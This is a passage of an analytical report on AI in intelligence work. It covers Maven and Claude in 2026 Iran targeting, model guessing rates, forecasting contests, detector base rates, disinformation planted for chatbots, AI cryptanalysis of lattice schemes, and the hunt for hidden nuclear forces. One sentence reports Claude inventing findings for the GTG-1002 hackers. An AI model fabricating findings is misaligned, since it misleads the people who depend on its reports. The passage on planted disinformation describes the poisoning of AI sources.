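AI programs transcribe and translate intercepted calls, label objects in images and sort documents by subject, so that analysts can search material nobody has reviewed. The backlog is worst for imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its satellites' images.

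The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to intelligence analysis. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, puts drone video, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or reject each one. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the system.

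Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is roughly right, halving the time spent gathering data would leave about seventeen times as much time for analysis.

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, the 2003 cell was working in a real war, whereas the enemy's behaviour in an exercise is partly scripted. An unnamed official has also claimed that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain, but CSIS gives no method for either figure.

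Other agencies have plans rather than results. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to be done "much faster" with AI.

These gains favour states that already collect a lot of intelligence. Software that clears backlogs does less for a country with two satellites, which has no 85-year backlog to clear. Errors in processing can also affect everyone who uses the results. An analyst who searches a million translated calls for the word "convoy" will miss a call in which the software translated the original word as "caravan".

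### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on Maven to pick top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

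Claude's role is less clear. The *Washington Post*, as summarised by OODA Loop, described it as part of the system that found and prioritised the 1,000 targets. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, notes that the details are not public.

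Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on to Maven. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing bomb damage are older than large language models, and Claude apparently helps operators use those tools without recommending targets itself. This fits CSIS's finding that the system is built so that users can ask questions in ordinary language and the language model can look for patterns across thousands of detections made by other models. Claude probably made Maven easier and faster to use, but no published evidence separates its contribution from the rest of the system's.

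The number of targets struck does not measure how much AI helped, because striking 1,000 targets in a day also takes enough aircraft and missiles, and a target list that staff may have built over years. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain also use AI in targeting, and that the new element in Iran was the scale and pace.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them students. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and listed the school as a target.

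Defense One concludes that Maven let the staff produce targets faster than they could check them. CSIS, by contrast, thinks the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, though its assessment relies partly on Palantir's own documents. The mistake in the database was about ten years old, so a slower campaign might also have acted on it. But a faster campaign acts on more such mistakes each day. If one entry in a hundred is out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong building a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten.

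More checking would not necessarily have slowed the campaign much. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with recent satellite images, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which seven people on duty at any time could finish in a day. A force that needs 20 people where it once needed 2,000 can spare enough staff for this, if its commanders decide to assign some of them to checking.

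### Analysis and the problem of guessing

In intelligence analysis, AI systems combine evidence from several sources, suggest explanations for it, estimate how likely events are and draft reports. An analyst who wonders why a rival state has moved fuel to a border can ask a model for possible reasons and the evidence that would distinguish them.

Models often guess when they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet at its highest effort setting, Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October 2026, the same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

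How often a model guesses instead of declining to answer greatly affects how far an analyst can trust its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so an agency comparing them on accuracy alone would see no difference. If one guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 40 questions and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 28 percent of all its answers are wrong. If the other guesses wrongly on 4 percent, it gives one or two wrong answers, and fewer than 3 percent of its answers are wrong.

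A wrong guess does more harm in intelligence than in most office work, because an agency can investigate a gap it knows about. If a model reports that nothing in the files explains the fuel, the agency can send a satellite to look, but it may stop looking if the model invents an exercise as the explanation. The test covers facts that models have to recall, and a model that can search an agency's documents would probably guess less often. But Claude invented findings for the GTG-1002 hackers even when it had access to their victims' files, so access to documents does not eliminate the problem.

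In an experiment reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI model. The researchers told one group's assistant to reason like an expert forecaster, and made another group's overconfident and careless about how common events are. Both groups were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

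The careless assistant helped about as much as the good one. Excluding one unusual question, the improvement was 41 percent with the good assistant and 29 percent with the careless one. People still gained from deliberately poor advice, perhaps because talking a question through makes them think harder. The participants were not professional analysts, who start from a higher level and might gain less. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026.

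### Forecasting against experts

AI systems now forecast about as well as experts on questions with public evidence. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI programs, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site, whom it calls Pros. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the combined forecast of the Pros. If an event happens, the bots' score for that question is:

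100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The results up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and the summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Did the Pros clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
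| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave 70 percent to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8 percent.

In spring, the two teams answered 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 were numeric and 9 were multiple choice. Metaculus gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' average score, which includes zero, so the result doesn't establish which team was better. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Individual experts are still hard to beat. In summer, four of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot.

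ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match them in November. In July, the institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind probably already had (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

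Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also cites the Metaculus Pros' wide lead over the bots, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring. The Metaculus contests use fresh forecasts from people who can read one another's comments, so much of the objection to ForecastBench does not apply to them.

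The complaint that AI systems copy market prices is harder to dismiss. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems are given the current price. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price and that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. The market questions are therefore a weak test of independent judgement for both people and AI systems.

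An intelligence service can't copy a betting market's price when nobody is betting on whether a particular brigade will leave its barracks. It also needs forecasts of rare events. A contest with 99 questions about events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance would most likely include none that happened. The contests are good evidence that AI can forecast car sales, petrol prices and company filings, but they can't measure its skill at predicting a surprise attack.

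Forecasting skill is also a weak source of relative power, because almost anyone can get it. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament that was open to the public. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents. A small foreign ministry could run a comparable system cheaply. A large intelligence service would still have an advantage if it gave the same system secret evidence that the ministry lacked.

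### Delivery

AI can cut a forty-page assessment to one page for a minister, write a longer version for the defence staff and answer follow-up questions at night. It can also help an agency decide what it may share with allies, which is usually slow because officials must check each document against disclosure rules. The Maven Smart System has a tool for this that, according to CSIS, includes a library of disclosure policies users can query through a language model and automatically sends approved material to partner countries.

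Faster intelligence sharing could matter a good deal to an alliance. If one member's satellite spots a missile launcher that will move in two hours, but approval to share its location takes a day, the information will be useless to an ally within the launcher's range. CSIS gives no figures for how much time the tool saves.

Summaries often mislead by leaving out uncertainty. An analyst may write that an attack is possible but that the main source has been wrong before. If a model drops the caveat about the source to fit the summary on one page, the minister reads a stronger warning than the evidence supports. A model can also produce more well-written reports than a minister has time to read, so the important one may go unread.

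In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing in the CIA's journal under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers rely on an agency to observe and interpret what they can't see for themselves. When analysts use AI, they delegate part of that work again. Decision-makers then have to trust analysts who may not be able to explain how the model reached its result.

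### Why precision can matter more than volume

Warning of an attack is one of an intelligence service's most important jobs and one of the hardest to automate, because real preparations are rare. Suppose Corvia uses an AI detector to look for attack preparations in 100,000 cases, each a week of activity at one foreign base. Preparations are under way in 100 of the cases. The detector catches 95 percent of these and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the harmless cases.

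That sounds like an excellent detector, but when it sounds an alarm, it is right only about 9 percent of the time. It catches 95 real cases, and 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless cases produces 999 false alarms. In general, if p is the share of cases that are real, s the share of real cases that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

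The table compares this detector with three others.

| Real cases caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Catching every real case barely changes the chance that one of Corvia's alarms is real, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent raises that chance to about 49 percent.

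The difference matters because people have to follow up the alarms. If Corvia's analysts can investigate 200 of them thoroughly and can't tell which are most likely to be real, they will find about 17 real cases with the original detector. With the lower false alarm rate there are 195 alarms, so they can investigate all of them and find 95 real cases.

Collecting more data can make alarms less reliable. AI would let Corvia watch ten times as many places, but it presumably already watches the most suspicious ones. If preparations are under way in only 1 in 10,000 of the added places, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms there will be real.

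Engineers usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before a detector sounds the alarm, so it misses more real cases. The detector in the last row misses 30 of the 100 real cases, and one of those could be the start of a war. Whether that is acceptable depends on what Corvia does when the alarm sounds. If Corvia only points another satellite at the base, it can tolerate many false alarms. If it calls up reservists, which is expensive and may alarm Estmark into doing the same, the alarm needs to be right much more often.

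Corvia can be more confident in an alarm if it checks other evidence. Suppose it has a second detector that is equally good but uses different evidence, such as intercepted calls instead of images, and makes independent mistakes. If both detectors raise an alarm, the chance that preparations are real is about 90 percent. Alarms are also more reliable in a political crisis, when real preparations are more likely. If 1 case in 20 is real, an alarm from the original detector alone is right 83 percent of the time.

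### Planted evidence and shared mistakes

The figures in that example assume that Estmark does nothing to change them. A real opponent can hide its preparations so that the detector misses them, or stage harmless activity that triggers a false alarm. Egypt staged such activity in 1973, repeatedly moving troops to the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel partly mobilised that spring for an attack that did not come. When Egypt prepared its real attack in October, Israeli intelligence judged the preparations to be another exercise. A model trained on the earlier troop movements could easily have classified them the same way.

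An opponent can also plant text for AI systems to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, 33 percent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, asked different questions and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation, mostly on subjects with few reliable sources. Newer models may do better, but intelligence services often study such subjects, so the lower figure is only partly reassuring.

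Pruet and colleagues say that one of the main unknowns is how good AI's insights are under deception and time pressure. They also warn that AI makes traps easier to design, and that a state whose AI plans further ahead than its rival's can set traps the rival can't see. In these traps, a move that looks good at first turns out badly several steps later. On this account, the gap between the two sides' systems matters more than how good either one is.

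Shared mistakes are a problem even when nobody is lying. If two analysts reach the same conclusion separately, their chief has more reason to believe it, but if both asked the same model, the second report may add nothing. In Corvia's case, when two independent detectors both raised an alarm, they were right 90 percent of the time. That falls to about 15 percent if the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, and to 9 percent, the same as for a single alarm, if it repeats every alarm.

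Using different companies' models would help only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The Metaculus contests also suggest that adding more models does not solve the problem. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best, though partly because many of the bots were poor.

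The American armed forces depended on a single model when the war with Iran began. Anthropic had supplied all the language model functions in the Maven Smart System, which CSIS estimates had about 80,000 users. A Pentagon official later promised that the department would never again rely on one model. He was concerned that the supplier might withdraw, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made likely. A second model would also give analysts a partial check on the first.

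### Trusting the machine too much

Human review is the usual answer to these problems, and Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Review works only if the reviewers are willing and able to disagree with the software. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a person. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

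The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among trained analysts. But the pattern suggests that an agency is most at risk a few months after it introduces AI, when most of its staff have used the software but have not yet seen it fail badly.

American intelligence agencies are adopting AI quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that it can't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, fears that American intelligence will become obsolete if it does not change. Both have a point, since an agency that refuses to use AI will read less of what it collects than rivals that use it. The risk is easiest to justify in processing, where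 an analyst can check a translation against the recording, whereas a wrong judgement about a rival's intentions may not come to light until the rival acts.

### When leaders do not act

Even a correct warning may not change what leaders do. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the worst mistakes came most often from the decision-makers who received the reports, sometimes from analysts, and seldom from the people who collected the information. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them as provocations or British tricks. Betts also doubted that reforms could solve the problem. If an agency warns more readily, it gives more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore its warnings.

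Robert Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) gave analysts a larger share of the blame. It examined the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the shah of Iran in 1979. Analysts believed the shah would use force if the protests became dangerous, so when he held back, they took it as a sign that he was not in danger. Nothing short of his fall could have clearly proved them wrong. Jervis's *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash* (2010) argued that leaders resist reports that their policy is failing because they need to appear confident and keep support for what they have already decided.

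AI could help more with the mistakes Jervis found among analysts than with those Betts found among leaders. An analyst could ask a model to list the assumptions behind a report, or the evidence that would show the shah was losing power. This takes almost no effort and can help even if the model is wrong. But the analyst still has to take the answer seriously, and a model trained on the agency's own past reports may repeat the same assumptions.

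The most promising use of AI with leaders may be to build a track record of forecasts. If a system has made a thousand forecasts and the events it rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time, a minister has a reason to listen even if they dislike the analyst. But such a record comes from ordinary events, and the minister could reasonably doubt that it applies to a war.

Evidence can also fail to persuade governments that trust each other. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British intelligence correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and shared much of what they knew. French and German officials could see the same troops at the border but doubted that Putin would make what they considered a foolish decision. The disagreement was about Putin's intentions, so better processing of the intelligence would not have settled it.

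Some leaders discourage analysts from giving warnings. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers that only silence protects their jobs. AI doesn't remove that pressure, because a person still decides which of a model's findings to pass on. A government that punishes unwelcome reports could therefore have better analytical software than a rival whose analysts feel safe to disagree, and still learn less from it.

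## Whether AI can expose secrets and hidden weapons

AI could help a government uncover a rival's secrets without a leak or theft. The government could work out a secret from unprotected facts, break the encryption on messages it has recorded, or use better sensors to find hidden weapons. The gains could range from a better bargaining position in trade talks to the ability to threaten another country's nuclear weapons.

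### Working out secrets from open facts

Pruet and colleagues separate social secrets from technological ones. A social secret is a fact about people, such as what ministers said about war plans in a cabinet meeting. It stays secret as long as security holds and outsiders can't predict how those people behave. A technological secret is knowledge about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick in weapon design, and a clever enough outsider can discover it independently.

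This happened to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In the early 1970s its mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely. GCHQ kept the idea secret, but American academics developed it independently and published their version in 1976. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to classified files to design a nuclear bomb. The laboratory considered their design credible, though they would still have needed nuclear material to build it.

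If AI can do this kind of research, it could expose such secrets much faster. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years and the designs of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. Pruet and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether secrets can still be kept that long.

AI probably threatens mathematical secrets more than cabinet secrets, because a model can check its own mathematics. A model that finds a new way to attack a cipher can test it on a small example, but it can't test a guess about what ministers said in the same way. Suppose Corvia's model estimates that Estmark's trade negotiator would accept a tariff of 8 percent. Corvia can bargain on that basis, but it won't learn whether the estimate was right until the talks end, and perhaps not even then. Many weapons secrets fall between these two cases. A model might suggest a quieter propeller, but engineers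 would have to build it and test it in water.

Pruet and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case AI could approximate what people said in private without spying on them. They rely on research showing that statistical methods can predict a good deal about human behaviour. That research is stronger on habits than on a single decision by a few ministers under pressure.

Habits can still reveal military secrets. In January 2018 a student noticed that the fitness company Strava's public map of exercise routes, compiled from its users' devices, showed the outlines of American bases in Syria and Afghanistan because soldiers had been jogging around them. No single run was secret, but together the runs showed where the bases were. An AI agent could search for similar patterns in shipping records, job advertisements and satellite images all at once. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security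 adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that she expected enemies to find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate.

A state can make its secrets harder to infer by varying its routines, restricting what its staff share or planting false patterns. In 2018, the Pentagon restricted location-tracking devices in operational areas. Such measures are harder for an open country, which has good reasons to publish its budgets, contracts and court cases. A closed country with equally good AI could therefore infer more about an open rival than the rival could about it.

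AI could also make some secrets easier to keep. Developing a new weapon used to require laboratories, test sites and many staff, which a rival could observe. Pruet and colleagues point out that if AI does more of the research inside a data centre, there may be almost nothing to see from outside. A state could then become better at both discovering its rivals' secrets and hiding its own.

### How a future break exposes old messages

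Most secure connections combine two kinds of cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. A faster cipher, usually AES, then uses that key to scramble the messages. Public-key cryptography relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set up but extremely hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product.

An eavesdropper who can't break an encrypted exchange today can store the whole exchange, then recover the key and read the messages if someone later solves the underlying mathematical problem. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

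The mathematician Michele Mosca expresses the danger as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years a message has to stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to replace its cryptography, and z the number of years until an adversary can break the old kind. Some secrets will come out too early if:

x + y > z

Suppose Estmark's diplomatic messages have to stay secret for ten years, Estmark needs five years to replace its encryption systems, and Corvia will be able to break the old ones eight years from now. Corvia will then read a message sent today two years before its secrecy period ends. It will read a message sent at the end of the fifth year only three years after it was sent, when it should have stayed secret for another seven. Estmark cannot protect messages that Corvia has already recorded.

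The gain goes mainly to states that can record a lot of traffic, for example through access to undersea cables. It also depends on how long the contents of the messages stay sensitive. A truck's position is worthless after a week, but an informant's name can still be dangerous decades later.

For a long time, the main worry was that quantum computers would break encryption. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind most public-key cryptography. Nobody has built one that large, but NIST, the American standards agency, has approved replacements that should resist it. The most important of these post-quantum algorithms are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signing messages so that the recipient knows who sent them. AI might also find a mathematical shortcut for breaking encryption, and this could happen without years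 of visible progress in building machines.

### Anthropic's lattice results

AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

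On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattices, which underlie the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions but seems to require enormous computation in hundreds. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the cryptography more efficient but gives an attacker something to exploit.

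An unreleased Claude model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it. The number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n^(c × log n), where n is the size of each structured block and c is a multiplier that depends partly on the number of blocks. This quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth, in which adding one to n multiplies the work by a fixed amount.

An attack whose running time grows slowly can still be impractical, because the multiplier can be very large. ML-KEM uses n = 256, so with base-2 logarithms the formula becomes 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. If c were 16, it would take 2^1024 steps, a number with more than 300 digits.

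The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concludes in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on the two standards need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The new attack's advantage over older ones appears as n grows, but the standards gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256.

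Some of Anthropic's results were reassuring. The company found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other findings strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, but it is stronger evidence when the model that searched has just found a new attack elsewhere.

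CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but can't say whether it will ever become practical. It still recommends moving to the NIST standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises organisations to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should switch to them faster, starting with the most critical systems.

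### The discoveries that nobody has published

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its papers, the NSA separately warned that AI companies had reported discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

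The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the British NCSC, told journalists that this warning concerned a new and valid discovery about algorithms other than those in the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed that the warning was about those papers. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

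On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The table shows how these discoveries differ from the lattice results.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
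| What they concern | Mathematics behind new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| Are the details public? | Yes | No |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Official view | NIST remains confident in its standards | No immediate and widespread threat, but switch faster |

Outsiders can check the lattice results but must trust the companies and the two governments about the rest. The companies' behaviour suggests they take the weaknesses seriously. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They were also among eight technology companies that backed the NSA's call (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

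The companies are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of their discoveries, but a warning can give clues. Within hours of the NSA's announcement, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, compared its new guidance with its standing recommendations. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of cryptographic methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (Valsorda, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He considered RSA, another common method, a possible stopgap. Nobody has confirmed his conclusion, and he called the post hastily drafted. Still, any foreign intelligence service could have made the same comparison and used it to decide which methods to attack with its own models.

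The US government knew about the weaknesses before other states did because American companies found and reported them. In principle, it could have used that time to read foreign traffic, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that the weaknesses were practical enough to allow it. The government gave up some of any advantage it had when it urged everyone to switch, since rivals can follow the same advice. Secrecy might not have preserved that advantage for long, because the two companies made their discoveries separately and, as they point out, "American labs are not the only research labs".

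A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw, because it affects every product that uses the method and engineers have to replace the method. The NSA warns that some devices may never be able to change the cryptography that verifies their built-in software, so their owners would have to replace the hardware. As with software patches, the country that finishes the replacement first gains an advantage, because it could read its rivals' traffic after they could no longer read its traffic.

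Uncertainty alone moved markets that week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

### Why hidden nuclear weapons deter

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. If a country has one, an enemy can't gain by striking first, because the enemy would still lose cities. Underground concrete silos protect some weapons, but most second-strike forces depend on hiding. Submarines hide in the ocean, and trucks move missiles along roads and through forests. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines for this purpose.

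An attacker has to destroy nearly everything. One surviving truck-mounted missile could destroy a city, and one submarine carries a dozen missiles or more. Suppose Corvia has N launchers and Estmark finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that Estmark finds them all is:

p^N

If Corvia has 100 launchers and Estmark's chance of finding each one, p, is 0.95, Estmark finds them all only about 0.6 percent of the time and misses five on average. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, p would have to be about 0.999. Estmark also has to destroy the launchers it finds. If p is 0.95 and its missiles destroy 90 percent of those it finds, more than 14 of the 100 survive on average.

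An attacker is more likely to find every submarine in a small fleet. If Corvia has five submarines instead and Estmark finds each with probability 0.9, Estmark finds all five about 59 percent of the time, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one can retaliate. Britain has even fewer, with four submarines that carry nuclear missiles and perhaps only one at sea, so an attacker might need to find just one hidden target.

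### When finds and misses are linked

In practice, hidden weapons are rarely found independently of one another. During the Second World War, German submarines used the Enigma cipher machine, so when the Allies could read its messages, they learned the locations of many submarines at the same time. In February 1942, the German navy changed the machine its Atlantic submarines used, and the Allies lost that knowledge for about ten months.

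The table shows how much such links matter. In every row Estmark finds 95 of Corvia's 100 launchers on average.

| What links the finds | Average survivors | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each find is independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| Weather: Estmark finds each launcher with probability 0.99 on nine days in ten and 0.59 on the tenth | 5 | 33% |
| One method that finds either all the launchers or none | 5 | 95% |
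| Five launchers are in a tunnel that no sensor can see into, and Estmark always finds the rest | 5 | 0% |

Linked successes can therefore make a disarming strike far more likely to succeed than the independent calculation suggests. With five submarines and p at 0.9, a method that finds all or none would succeed 90 percent of the time instead of 59. But when such a method fails, it misses every target, so in the third row one attack in twenty would leave all 100 launchers ready to retaliate.

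Estmark's planners would need to know which row they were in, and they can't learn that from an average success rate in exercises. They might find 95 percent of their own trucks in a test and still not know about the tunnel. Corvia can make itself safer by keeping different kinds of weapons, so that one broken cipher or one new sensor doesn't expose them all.

### Finding submarines and trucks

Navies mostly hunt submarines by listening for them, but they can also look for the small disturbance a metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues describe efforts to use AI to separate that signal from background noise and combine it with other evidence. AI might also help scientists discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough of this kind.

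The ocean's size is still a formidable obstacle to finding submarines. If a submarine patrols 5 million square kilometres and each sensor can detect it from 5 kilometres away, each sensor covers about 79 square kilometres and the hunter needs roughly 64,000 of them. Doubling the range cuts this to 16,000, but because the magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, the sensors must be eight times as sensitive. Even a large scientific advance may therefore leave much of the ocean unwatched. A hunter can reduce the search area by following submarines as they leave port or by watching narrow straits.

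Mobile missiles on land are easier to see but move faster. Radar satellites can photograph them at night and through cloud, drones can follow them, and intercepted radio messages can suggest where to look. AI can sort this evidence quickly, which matters because a location soon goes out of date. After half an hour, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only a ninth as large. Roads and terrain limit where the truck can go.

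AI can shorten the time between photographing a mobile missile launcher and identifying it, but not the flight time of the missile sent to destroy it. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. The launcher could move in that time, so the attacker would have to keep watching it and redirect the missile in flight, or attack from much closer. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces flew many missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers and could not confirm that their aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors and computers have improved greatly since then, but Iraq also had far less territory to hide launchers in than Russia or China has.

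### The dispute over how long hiding will work

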